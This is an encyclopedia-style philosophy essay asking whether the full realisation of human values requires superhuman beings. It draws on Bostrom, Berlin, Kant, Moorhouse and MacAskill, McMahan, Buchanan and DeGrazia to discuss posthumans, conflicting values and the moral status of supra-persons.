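# Whether the full realisation of human values requires superhuman beings

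## The question and the argument behind it

Whether the full realisation of human values requires superhuman beings is a question in ethics, and partly in metaethics, the study of what values are and where they come from. One thing humans value is understanding the universe. Many people want a complete scientific theory of it for its own sake, and generations of scientists have worked towards one, but nobody knows whether a human brain could hold such a theory. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, suggests that a mind far above the human level might have concepts that human brains cannot generate, just as even a clever dog will never grasp what a stock market is. If the true theory of the universe needs such concepts, then humans want something that only a greater mind could have.

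The necessity claim is that the full realisation of human values requires superhuman beings to come into existence and continue to exist. A superhuman being is any being whose central capacities greatly exceed those of any present human, whatever its origin. It could be a remote descendant, a person altered by technology, or a machine. "Full" might mean reaching a threshold, reaching a maximum, achieving every kind of value there is, or finishing a project. Someone could accept the necessity claim on one of these meanings and reject it on another.

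### What "human values" could mean

"Human values" can refer to what humans value, or to what they would value on full reflection. People value many things that don't benefit them personally, such as the survival of a forest they will never visit. They also value things that nobody has yet achieved. Torres quotes I. F. Clarke, who in 1971 called world peace, universal prosperity, the reign of law and the brotherhood of man "the unfinished business of the human race".

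"Human values" can also refer to what is good for humans, meaning whatever makes a person's life go better for them. Bostrom (2008) uses this sense in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, where he argues that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman, that is, to gain a healthspan, a mind or an emotional life far beyond what anyone can now attain. What people value often differs from what is good for them. For example, a mathematician who ruins her health working on a proof values the proof, but pursuing it may still be bad for her.

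On a third reading, "human values" are the excellences that humans display. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes the philosopher Johann Frick, who lists complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge, and a sense of history. Humans can have such an excellence without caring much about it, and they can care a great deal about things they are bad at, such as peace.

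How plausible the necessity claim looks depends on what "human values" means. If it means what is good for humans, it is hard to see how another being's success could complete it, unless humans themselves become the superhuman beings. If it means human excellence, a superhuman mathematician would have more mathematical ability than any human, but that ability may no longer be a human excellence. If it means what humans value, no such difficulty arises at the outset, because people already value things outside their own lives. The necessity claim is about human values in this third sense.

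It also concerns final value, which Frick defines as the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from any use it has for anyone. Money normally has only instrumental value, since people want it for what it buys. If people wanted a theory of the universe solely for the technology it would yield, a device that supplied the technology would satisfy them, and it would hardly matter whether anyone understood the theory.

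### The argument

Laid out in steps, the case for the necessity claim runs as follows.

1. Beings with human capacities cannot fully realise some of what humans value, or would value on reflection.
2. Superhuman beings could realise it.
3. Their doing so would count as the realisation of human values.
4. The realisation takes so long, or is so open-ended, that such beings must last.

Therefore the full realisation of human values requires that superhuman beings come to exist and continue to exist.

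Premise 1 is about capacity, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about time. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Derek Parfit describes people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, and who think that the highest achievements in these areas will come in future centuries. That view doesn't require superhuman beings, because ordinary people might reach those achievements given enough time.

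The premise also gets little support from the fact that no single person could do the work, since no single person produced today's physics either. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, emphasises cooperation, which he thinks allowed humans to "form something greater than ourselves". The fair comparison is therefore with all the humans who might ever live, sharing libraries and instruments and building on one another's results. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. Premise 1 is true only if even they would fall short, and only if the reason is the nature of human minds rather than a lack of time.

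Without Premise 2, the necessity claim could be true but uninformative. Any statement of the form "this cannot happen unless that happens" is true when the first thing cannot happen at all. If no possible mind could hold a complete theory of the universe, it would be true that nobody can complete the theory unless superhuman beings exist, but it would be equally true with any other condition in their place. The claim is informative only if superhuman beings could succeed where humans fail.

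Being "more than human" is also different from being "superhuman". People with slightly better memories, or with one additional sense, might be able to finish the theory without greatly exceeding present humans. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that humans fall far short. The example of the dog does not show this, because it illustrates a large gap without measuring the one that humans face.

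Premise 3 depends on what people want. Someone who hopes for a cure for a disease gets her wish whoever finds it, but someone who wants to climb a certain mountain doesn't get hers when a stranger climbs it. The wish to understand the universe could be a wish that someone understand it or a wish that we do. Finneron-Burns draws on Bernard Williams to allow for the second possibility. From the point of view of the cosmos, it would make no difference whether humans or robots did the science, but it may matter to us that humans do it. Some values seem even more closely tied to human activity. Samuel Scheffler's list of what would vanish along with humanity, which Torres quotes, includes singing, dancing, intimate friendship, family celebrations and jokes.

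Another worry about premise 3 is who would judge whether human values had been realised. Blackford observes in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later evaluate the decision to enhance. Superhuman beings might conclude that human values had been realised, using standards that no present human shares. Their verdict would then be weak evidence that what humans now value had come about.

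Premise 4 holds better for some values than for others. If the value of a scientific theory lies in the achievement, the beings who finished it could die out the next day and the value would still be fully realised. If the value lies in someone's understanding the universe, there must continue to be someone who understands it. World peace is different again, because people who value it mean a peace that lasts.

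### Neighbouring claims that are weaker or stronger

Many claims in favour of superhuman beings are much weaker than the claim that fully realising human values requires them. Bostrom argues in his 2008 paper that some posthuman ways of being would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for humans. Both could be true in a world where ordinary humans realise everything they value, because a new kind of life can be worth having even if existing values don't require it.

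The claim that superhuman beings would help is also weaker than the claim that they are necessary. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) reports William MacAskill's suggestion that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could replace human researchers and so keep research going while the population falls. That gives anyone who wants science to continue a reason to want such machines. But it doesn't show that humans couldn't have reached the same results more slowly, and if they could, the necessity claim is false.

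Whether enhancement should be permitted is a separate question from whether the full realisation of human values requires superhuman beings. Transhumanists favour using technology to take people past their present biological limits. According to Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), they believe that enhancement should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over it. Their opponents, whom he calls bioconservatives, are generally against enhancement, and he counts Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama among them. Either position is compatible with any view of the necessity claim. A person might accept that human values require superhuman beings and still think it wrong to create them, because of the risks to people alive now.

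Two statements come much closer. Torres, a critic of both Ord and Bostrom, quotes Ord's view that rising to our full potential would likely involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and Bostrom's that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe (roughly, the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become). Both statements are hedged, and both are about potential. To reach the necessity claim, one has to add that fulfilling humanity's potential is what humans value, or would value after enough thought, and many people would want an argument for that.

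Derek Shiller argues that if artificial creatures would live significantly better lives than humans, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them. The necessity claim does not imply this, because superhuman beings could exist alongside ordinary humans. If some human values can only be realised in human lives, the full realisation of human values would require both.

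### Who would have to exist

"Human extinction" can mean two different things. Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything takes its place, and "final extinction" for its permanent disappearance with no successors. If genetically altered posthumans arose over a generation or two and the last unaltered humans then died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same would be true if a machine took over, killed everyone and survived, so avoiding final extinction isn't necessarily good.

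Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status. Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that a being has moral status insofar as it or its interests matter morally in their own right. Many philosophers hold that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is necessary and sufficient for moral status. They disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees, so that a mouse's pain might count for less than a person's equally intense pain. Torres points out that when "human" is used this broadly, two people can agree that humanity must survive but hold opposite views about whether our species should.

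The least demanding of the rival answers is that the humans alive now suffice. On this answer, people realise what they value by loving their children, making music and doing useful work, and none of it depends on later people. Lenman (2002) comes close to this in *On becoming extinct*, where he argues that, from an abstract and impersonal perspective, it does not matter when humanity disappears. But he also thinks it reasonable for people to want successors who will think about them and their work after they die, so some of what they value does depend on later people. Torres accepts, with qualifications, that human extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short. That is a view about what makes extinction bad, so someone could hold it and still grant that many human projects would be left unfinished.

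Other philosophers think that people must go on existing, and that ordinary people are enough. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and on her account it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Frick holds that humanity has final value, which gives us reason to ensure that it survives in a flourishing state. Neither directly addresses the question of full realisation, but someone who bases an answer on their views can accept much of premise 4, since someone must continue to exist. They will reject premise 1 or premise 3, on the grounds either that humans can do everything their values require or that it would not count if anyone else did it.

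A more permissive answer is that any being with the right values would suffice. Mogensen describes a way of caring about survival that focuses on the quality of the values governing the future. On this view, the minds and bodies of later beings need not resemble ours, provided they became alien for the right reasons. Ord, similarly, would count new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity. Unlike the necessity claim, this answer sets no minimum level of ability. A society of machines no cleverer than people could qualify if it cared about the right things, but intelligence without those values would not be enough. The two positions would agree only if beings without superhuman abilities could not fully realise the right values even when they held them.

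The remaining answer is that no being, however capable, can fully realise human values. The values might conflict, so that more freedom means less security at every level of ability. Or there might be no point at which all of them have been realised, just as there is no last piece of music to write. Arthur Schopenhauer, as Torres recounts, thought that people are trapped in perpetual cycles of need and boredom, and a superhuman being that still wanted things would presumably be trapped in them too. These are all reasons to reject premise 2, but some beings might still come nearer to full realisation than others. A defender of superhuman beings could therefore make the weaker claim that such beings would realise human values more fully than humans can.

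## What it would mean to realise values fully

The claim that fully realising human values requires superhuman beings looks more or less plausible depending on whether "full" means reaching a threshold, reaching a maximum, realising every kind of good or finishing a project. On some of these meanings, humans can realise much of what they value without help, but on others even superhuman beings could not realise values fully.

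### Thresholds, maxima, kinds and projects

Literacy is a value with a natural threshold. Once every adult in a country can read a newspaper or a contract, the country has fully achieved literacy, even though some people read better than others. Let h be the highest level of a value that beings with human capacities could ever reach, s the highest level that superhuman beings could reach, and T the threshold for full realisation. Fully realising the value requires superhuman beings exactly when h < T ≤ s. If T is no higher than h, humans suffice, and if T is above s, even superhuman beings cannot fully realise the value. Anyone who claims that superhuman beings are necessary therefore has to say where the threshold lies and justify it by what people value. A threshold beyond human reach is easier to justify for a complete theory of the universe than for health or friendship, where most people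 would probably be content with a level that some humans already enjoy.

If "full" means a maximum, it becomes much easier, perhaps too easy, to argue that fully realising human values requires superhuman beings. Suppose that more ability always brings more of a value. Then humans never reach the maximum, because a more capable being could do better. But the same reasoning applies to that being, so superhuman beings would reach the maximum only if the value stopped increasing at a level of ability they could attain. One could instead measure each kind of being against the best its own kind can do, but then humans would realise a value fully by doing as well as humans can, and superhuman beings would not be required.

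Some values have no maximum. If each new theorem adds the same amount to the value of mathematics, and there is always another theorem to prove, then the total has no upper bound and no mathematician can complete it. A value can also have an upper bound that nobody reaches. Suppose a being of ability n, where n is a whole number, brings a value to the level 1 − 1/n. A being of ability 10 gets to 0.9, and a being of ability 1,000 gets to 0.999. Every being falls short of 1, and a being of greater ability always gets closer. In both cases full realisation is impossible, so the claim that it requires superhuman beings is true but uninformative, because anything at all is necessary for something impossible.

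Whether fully realising a value requires superhuman beings can depend on the threshold for "full", even when the value and the beings stay the same. Suppose that the greatest human ability is 50 and the greatest superhuman ability is 200, so that humans can realise the value to degree 0.98 and superhuman beings to 0.995. Only superhuman beings can realise it fully if the threshold is 0.99, but humans can too if the threshold is 0.95.

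Fully realising a value such as art could instead mean achieving every kind of it at least once. Humans would then fall short if even one kind were closed to them, however well they did at the rest, and the same would be true of superhuman beings. If some jokes are funny only to creatures who live roughly as humans do, achieving every kind would require both humans and superhuman beings. If there are infinitely many kinds, nobody could achieve them all.

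Projects are simpler, at least when they have a last step. Doctors finished eradicating smallpox, for example. The necessity claim holds for a project if humans could never take the last step and superhuman beings could. Many human aims aren't like eradicating smallpox, though. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that every solution to a social problem creates a new situation with its own problems. Children get the freedom and prosperity their grandparents longed for, and then face difficulties that these created. If he is right, building a just society has no last step. Berlin quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who wrote that an infinitely remote end is "not an end, but, if you like, a trap".

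### Goods that conflict

Berlin's main argument is about realising values together, rather than one at a time. He thinks that moral philosophers from Socrates to the nineteenth century mostly shared three assumptions: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together into a single whole. People might be too feeble-witted or too corrupt to find the answers, but perhaps angels or God know them. On this view, any failure to harmonise our values would be a failure of ability, so superhuman beings could succeed where we fail.

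Berlin denies that the answers all fit together. Reading Machiavelli first persuaded him of this. Machiavelli set the bold, patriotic virtues that built Rome beside the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering. A state founded on one set cannot live by the other, and Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing between them. Berlin adds that liberty conflicts with equality, justice with mercy, and spontaneity with planning. He argues, roughly, that people pursue several things as ends in themselves, and that some of these ends exclude one another. A perfect whole would have to contain them all, so it is incoherent as well as out of reach. In a passage of *Two Concepts of Liberty* that The Open University reprints, he writes that if some ideals exclude others in principle, total human fulfilment is "a formal contradiction, a metaphysical chimera".

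In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait*, Berlin (1996) says that nobody can conceive of a world combining all the ultimate values if they are incompatible. One could reply that the clash only looks inevitable to us, and that a greater mind might conceive of such a world. But Berlin had already responded to this in his 1988 address, where he says that if people tell us justice and mercy are in perfect harmony in some other world, they don't mean by those words what we mean. This is a problem for a defender of superhuman beings, because if such beings mean by "justice" and "mercy" what we mean, the conflict remains, and if they mean something else, what they have achieved isn't what we value.

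Berlin's response works only where values conflict because of what they mean, and several of his examples aren't of that kind. He mentions an artist whose devotion to his work plunges his family into squalor. That conflict is over time and money, and a richer artist, or one who needed less sleep, might have had both the masterpiece and the happy family. Spontaneity and planning may be hard to combine in one person, but a society can contain both spontaneous people and planners. Justice and mercy are a better example for Berlin. If rigorous justice means giving an offender exactly the punishment he deserves, and mercy means giving him less, no judge, however wise, can do both to the same offender.

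Suppose two goods have levels x and y, and that each is fully realised at level 1.

The first kind of conflict between goods comes from limited capacity. In a simple model, a being with capacity R can realise two goods at any levels x and y for which x² + y² ≤ R². With R = 1, it can realise one good fully and the other not at all, or each at a level of about 0.71. To realise both fully, at level 1, it needs R² to be at least 2, so R must be at least √2, or about 1.41. If humans have a capacity of 1 and superhuman beings a capacity of 1.5, only superhuman beings can realise both goods fully.

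Now let x be the share of offenders who get the full punishment they deserve, and y the share who get less out of mercy. By definition, nobody belongs to both groups, so x + y ≤ 1. Raising both to 1 would require a sum of 2. This condition does not include R, so no increase in capacity makes any difference.

One can tell which sort of conflict it is by asking whether both goods could be fully realised together in any possible world. There could be a rich painter with a happy family, but no offender could get exactly what he deserves and also get less.

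Even when two values conflict by definition, both can be realised up to some threshold. If nobody wants mercy in more than a tenth of cases, a court can show mercy in those and do strict justice in the rest. Berlin thinks that people can balance such claims, with "so much liberty and so much equality", and he grants that some of the great goods are compatible. His argument rules out a world with every ultimate value at its maximum. It leaves open whether superhuman beings, or humans by themselves, could bring all human values up to some reasonable level.

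### Fullness through many ordinary people

Many ordinary beings together, rather than one greater being, might realise human values fully. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant claimed that the human capacities connected with reason are "to be fully developed only in the race, not in the individual". He argued that reason doesn't work by instinct but needs trial, practice and instruction, so a single person would have to live excessively long to learn to use all their capacities. Since life is short, this takes a series of generations, perhaps too many to count, each passing on what it has learned.

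Kant also assumes that all of a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop completely, which few biologists would now accept. Without that premise, there is no guarantee that the species will ever develop its capacities fully. The point about lifespans still holds, but it favours ordinary humans a little less than it first seems to. If a short life is the only obstacle, many generations can overcome it, but so could one person with an enormously long life, who would be posthuman in Bostrom's sense. On Kant's reasoning, such a person might be enough but is not necessary.

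Kant thinks humans can never completely solve the problem of just government. People abuse their freedom unless they have a master, but the master is also human and so needs a master too. Kant compares human nature to crooked wood, from which nobody can build anything perfectly straight. More time would not help, since the fault is in human nature, and the claim that superhuman beings are necessary depends on this kind of shortfall. A ruler without the fault would have to be something other than human. But Kant also says that nature wills humans to produce by themselves everything that goes beyond their animal existence. On that view, people who received justice from a superhuman ruler would not have achieved what they were meant to achieve.

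Wilhelm von Humboldt found a similar fullness among people living at the same time, and the American political philosopher John Rawls takes up his idea of social union. Nobody can develop all their talents, because practising one takes time away from the others, but people who live and work together can share in what each has developed. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives the example of an orchestra in which every player could have learned any of the instruments. Each has mastered one, and by playing together they realise the powers of all. *Social union* (2015), a reference entry on Rawls, reports that he describes the just society as a "social union of social unions", partly to answer the charge that his theory cannot account for the value of community.

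Kant's and Rawls's accounts help most if the goal is for humanity to achieve every kind of good, since a million people can cover far more kinds than one person can. They help less if the goal is a very high level of a single good. A million high jumpers can't jump any higher than the best of them, and if an achievement has to take place within a single mind, adding people increases the number of attempts but not anyone's ability. Spreading fullness over the species also doesn't help if people want fullness in each life. Kant admits that it is strange for the earlier generations to labour on a building that only the latest will have the good fortune to live in.

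### Adding up excellence

People who speak of humanity's highest achievements are often perfectionists, meaning they think excellence, or the development of a being's central capacities, is good in itself. Whether a perfectionist should prefer a longer future or one with greater excellence depends on how amounts of excellence combine into an overall value.

One possible answer is a "maximax" criterion, which ranks possible worlds solely by the highest value that the most perfect individual or individuals achieve. Mogensen reads Parfit's remark that the highest achievements would come in future centuries as expressing this criterion. Under it, a long future matters only because it gives more chances for someone to achieve a higher value.

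The philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects maximax. According to Mogensen, Hurka also finds adding up excellence less plausible than averaging it, or than using a rule that behaves like an average when there are many people. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. His later films may contain real achievements, but they fall well below the standard he had set.

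The table below compares three imaginary futures, with one number for the excellence that each generation achieves.

| Future | Generations | Total | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | three at 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Long | three at 8, then seven at 5 | 59 | 5.9 | 8 |
| High | three at 8, then six at 2, then one at 14 | 50 | 5 | 14 |

Adding ranks the long future first, averaging the short one, and maximax the high one. A perfectionist who adds can be content with a great many ordinary humans. One who averages should want the species to continue only if later generations will do better than the average so far. If only superhuman beings could reach 14, maximax makes the strongest case for them, but it also counts six nearly wasted generations as no loss, which is hard to accept. Superhuman beings who stayed at 14 for many generations would do well on all three rules.

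Hurka also defends what he calls the single-peak perfection principle. On this principle, the first instance of an achievement, such as the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem, is the most valuable, and the value of repetitions diminishes to zero. If each repetition is worth half as much as the one before, endless repetitions add no more in total than the first instance was worth. A longer future is then worth much more than a shorter one only if people keep doing new things. As Mogensen points out, unless the space of possible achievements is large enough, the value of humanity's achievements must eventually decline. If humans ran out of first achievements, superhuman beings might still have some left to make. But humans may never run out, since mathematics alone might supply new theorems for as long as the species lasts.

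These rules rank futures, but they don't define full realisation. A total has no maximum if another good generation can always follow the last one. An average or a peak has a maximum only if excellence has a limit that can be reached, not one that can only be approached, as 1 − 1/n approaches 1.

### Potential and the best achievable future

Writers on humanity's future commonly use the word "potential", often as a stand-in for full realisation. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) quotes two definitions that rely on it. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the early extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic, lasting loss of "its potential for desirable future development". Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

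Greaves considers three ways to define "potential" precisely. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. But a good future hardly ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. In her other example, a worldwide dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, so the best possible future is nearly as good as before, yet the dictatorship is surely an existential catastrophe. The second definition is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The third is expected value on the assumption that humanity follows the best course of action. Greaves rejects the third, since a permanent dictatorship is catastrophic precisely because people would not be following the best course. She concludes that definitions based on potential,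 properly understood, amount to definitions based on expected value.

Measuring humanity's potential by the expected value of its future may be the right way to define a catastrophe, but it is a poor account of what fulfilling that potential would mean. If humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 or one worth 0, the expected value is 50, so the good outcome would fulfil its potential twice over. When Ord writes of rising to our full potential, he presumably means something closer to the best possible future. On that reading, full realisation again means reaching a maximum, and there may be no best possible future.

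Bostrom's 2013 paper, the source of Greaves's definition, also uses the idea of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. Maturity concerns only what a civilisation is able to do, and a mature civilisation could still use its powers for something worthless, which Bostrom also counts as an existential catastrophe. Many human values don't depend on maturity, since two people can be the closest of friends without much control over nature. This definition of maturity doesn't mention superhuman beings, although a mature civilisation might well be able to create them.

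In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most good futures would contain very little of the best achievable value. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A "eutopia" has at least 90 percent of the value of a best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50 percent. They set these values by comparing gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as a eutopia if a 50-50 gamble between the eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

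Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, science advances safely, and animals suffer very little. They argue that a single flaw could still deprive this world of most of its possible value, even though most readers would probably consider it close to the best anyone could hope for. For example, its people might have the wrong view of how large a population should be, or they might treat conscious computer programs as property.

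They model this by multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, only about 7 percent of the value at the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48. These results depend heavily on the decision to multiply. If four factors are at 1 and one is at 0.1, multiplying them gives a value of 0.1, while averaging them gives 0.82.

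Moorhouse and MacAskill also give arguments that don't depend on this model. If value rises in proportion to resources, they calculate, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the best achievable value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has an upper limit, they find that most views of this type make other demands that are just as strict, such as an almost complete absence of anything bad. They find one type of view on which great futures are easy to reach. It sets a low limit on the value that humanity can add to the universe, and it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. They think this view is implausible, partly because it allows a tiny change to make an enormous difference. If a million galaxies of good things were exactly offset by a million galaxies of bad things, adding one common-sense utopia around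 a single extra star would turn that future from no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

The calculation assumes that any two prospects can be ranked, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some moral views reject this. Berlin's probably does. He follows the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico in thinking that the Homeric Greeks could create the *Iliad* because they had a vision of the world that later people don't share, and that it is absurd to call Racine a better poet than Sophocles. If many of the greatest goods can't be ranked against each other, there may be no fact about what share of the best achievable value a future contains.

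Their argument also gives the necessity claim less support than it may seem to. They mostly list errors of moral judgement, which superhuman beings could also make. Only one part of the argument directly concerns human capacities. Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky both described moments of joy so great that they would have given up years of life for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that this was hyperbole, but they point out that the two men had very similar brains and that more complex minds might have experiences far beyond either man's. If so, humans cannot reach the maximum. That wouldn't mean that a human life lacks anything humans value, and a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future as barren or hollow because it has only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value.

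Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion is hard to believe. If it is correct, we should prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if one of those were guaranteed. Someone who would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain judges that it has more than half the value of the best feasible future. Nothing in the description of the common-sense utopia requires anyone to be superhuman.

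## What counts as a superhuman being

A being could exceed present humans in its abilities, in how well its life goes, or in how much its interests matter morally. Being superior in one of these respects doesn't guarantee being superior in the others. For example, a brilliant physicist with severe depression has far greater abilities than most people, but she may well have a worse life, and her interests matter as much as anyone else's.

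Bostrom argues that it could be good to become posthuman, and he distinguishes a being's capacities, the value of its life and its moral status. By the value of a life he means how well it goes for the person living it. Someone who dies of a painful illness at 15, after years of extreme poverty and isolation, typically has a worse life than someone who enjoys 80 years of friendship and achievement, but the two can have equal moral status. He assumes for the sake of argument that humans and posthumans would also have equal status. He does not claim that greater capacities always make a life better, and he says that some posthuman ways of living would be horrible, just as some human ones are.

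### Bostrom's definition of a posthuman

On Bostrom's definition, a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is "a general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He lists three general central capacities:

- **Healthspan** is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive, both mentally and physically.
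- **Cognition** covers general intellectual capacities, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties, such as the capacity to understand and appreciate music, humour or mathematics.
- **Emotion** is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with appropriate feelings to situations and other people.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the list is complete or that its items are sharply distinct. A being needs only one posthuman capacity to meet the definition, regardless of where it came from or what it is made of.

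Bostrom points out that some people already remain healthy, active and productive until 70, so a healthspan has to go far beyond that age to count as posthuman. A woman who stayed healthy until she was 300 would therefore be posthuman, even if she were otherwise ordinary. She would have time to master several sciences and combine what specialists now know separately. But if Kant is right about generations, a succession of ordinary people might do as well, so human values may not require anyone like her.

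Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether a mind that is superhuman only in mathematics counts as posthuman. It does if greatly exceeding the human maximum in one listed faculty is enough, but not if cognition as a whole must do so. The word "general" favours the stricter reading. On either reading, a program that printed correct proofs but understood nothing would not qualify, because the faculty Bostrom lists is the capacity to understand and appreciate mathematics. The classification hardly matters for the necessity claim. If people want someone to understand a piece of mathematics that no human could follow, this mind can give them what they want, even if it doesn't understand humour.

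An upload is a person's mind copied into software and run on a computer. If its memory, reasoning and feelings are ordinary, it isn't posthuman in cognition or emotion. It might still be posthuman in healthspan, because software doesn't have to age, although it isn't obvious what physical health would mean for an upload. If such an upload were bound to break down after 70 years, it would not be posthuman at all. Whether an upload would still be part of humanity is a separate question.

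Some spectacular abilities don't count either. *Weak transhumanism*, an article on moderate and radical enhancement, treats the ability to run at 100 miles an hour as a radical enhancement, but one that gives no grounds for debating the runner's moral status. Running speed isn't on Bostrom's list, so the runner isn't posthuman unless it should be added.

Bostrom's definition compares a being with the best that any individual human can attain, but the claim that superhuman beings are necessary requires a comparison with all humans working together. A mind that merely did the work of a thousand physicists could be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but it would not be necessary, because a thousand physicists could do the same work.

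### McMahan's supra-persons

A supra-person, or "post-person" as some authors say, is a being with a higher moral status than ours, which none of the beings described so far needs to have. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, introduces supra-persons as beings whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He then asks whether they would have a higher moral status, whereas later writers usually make that status part of the definition.

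McMahan's argument starts from the common belief that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one of us to benefit others. Yet most people accept that killing one innocent person could be permissible if it were the only way to save a very large number of innocent people from being killed. McMahan infers that protection against sacrifice comes in degrees. Most people think animals have little of it and adult humans have a great deal, so a being could have even more.

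Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about a thousand others, and that supra-persons live much longer than we do and have a much greater capacity for well-being. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons could then justify killing one ordinary person, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

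If our greater psychological capacities give us a higher status than chimpanzees, supra-persons should presumably have a higher status than us, since the gap between their capacities and ours would be even larger. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that our status comes from belonging to the human species. But McMahan replies that most people think fetuses have less protection than adults, though fetuses are human too. Supra-persons might also differ from us enough to form a new species, and an appeal to species could then equally well place them above us. McMahan finds the idea that the only important threshold lies just below humans "too congenial to be true", but concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

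### Buchanan's threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan set out the main case against supra-persons in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). It has three premises.

1. Persons have their moral status because they have a certain capacity, such as the capacity to reason about what to do and to hold one another accountable.
2. Everyone who has this capacity has the same status, however well or badly they exercise it.
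3. Enhancement would only give people more of the capacity they already have.

It follows that an enhanced person would still have the status of a person. Buchanan supports premise 2 by observing that some people reason much better than others, but we don't think this gives them a higher status. He adds that nobody has explained what a threshold above personhood would be like. He doesn't regard this as decisive, and warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

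The equality of existing people is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it seems. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) uses the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacity changes a being's moral status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but a large enough improvement might.

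If personhood begins at 10 on a scale of practical reasoning and the best human scores 20, a strong threshold gives a being that scores 1,000 the same status as one that scores 10. A weak threshold might give everyone from 10 to 100 equal status and a being at 1,000 a higher one. Both views imply that all human persons are equal, so we can't use that equality to decide between them. Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes at a language school, where students of slightly different ability share an intermediate class but much better ones go to the advanced class.

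McMahan questions premise 3 instead. He suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present capacities would not raise anyone's status. But enhancing several capacities together might produce a new one, much as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from capacities found in animals. One of his examples is the kind of free will that most people believe they have and many philosophers think they lack. If such free will is possible and supra-persons had it, they would have what many people believe raises humans above animals. Another example is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which might be better for moral agency than empathy is. This reply is harder for Buchanan to resist, because he could be right about the threshold for personhood and still have to accept a higher one. But nobody knows whether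 any enhancement would produce such capacities.

### Respect or interests

According to the philosopher David DeGrazia, what counts as a superhuman being depends on whether moral status rests on respect or on interests. On the respect model, persons have a higher status than other sentient beings because they are rational and accountable, and this makes them inviolable or nearly so. On the interests model, every sentient being has moral status because it has interests, and no being has a higher status than that.

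DeGrazia argues that the respect model implies that there could be a status above ours. He imagines a population in the year 2145 whose members are impartial whenever morality requires it and judge as well under stress as at leisure. They fail to act on their judgements so rarely that they regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. He argues that accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite friends of the family, but the respect model gives it a lower status because its accountability falls so far short of ours. Our accountability would likewise fall far short of the imagined population's, so they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above dogs.

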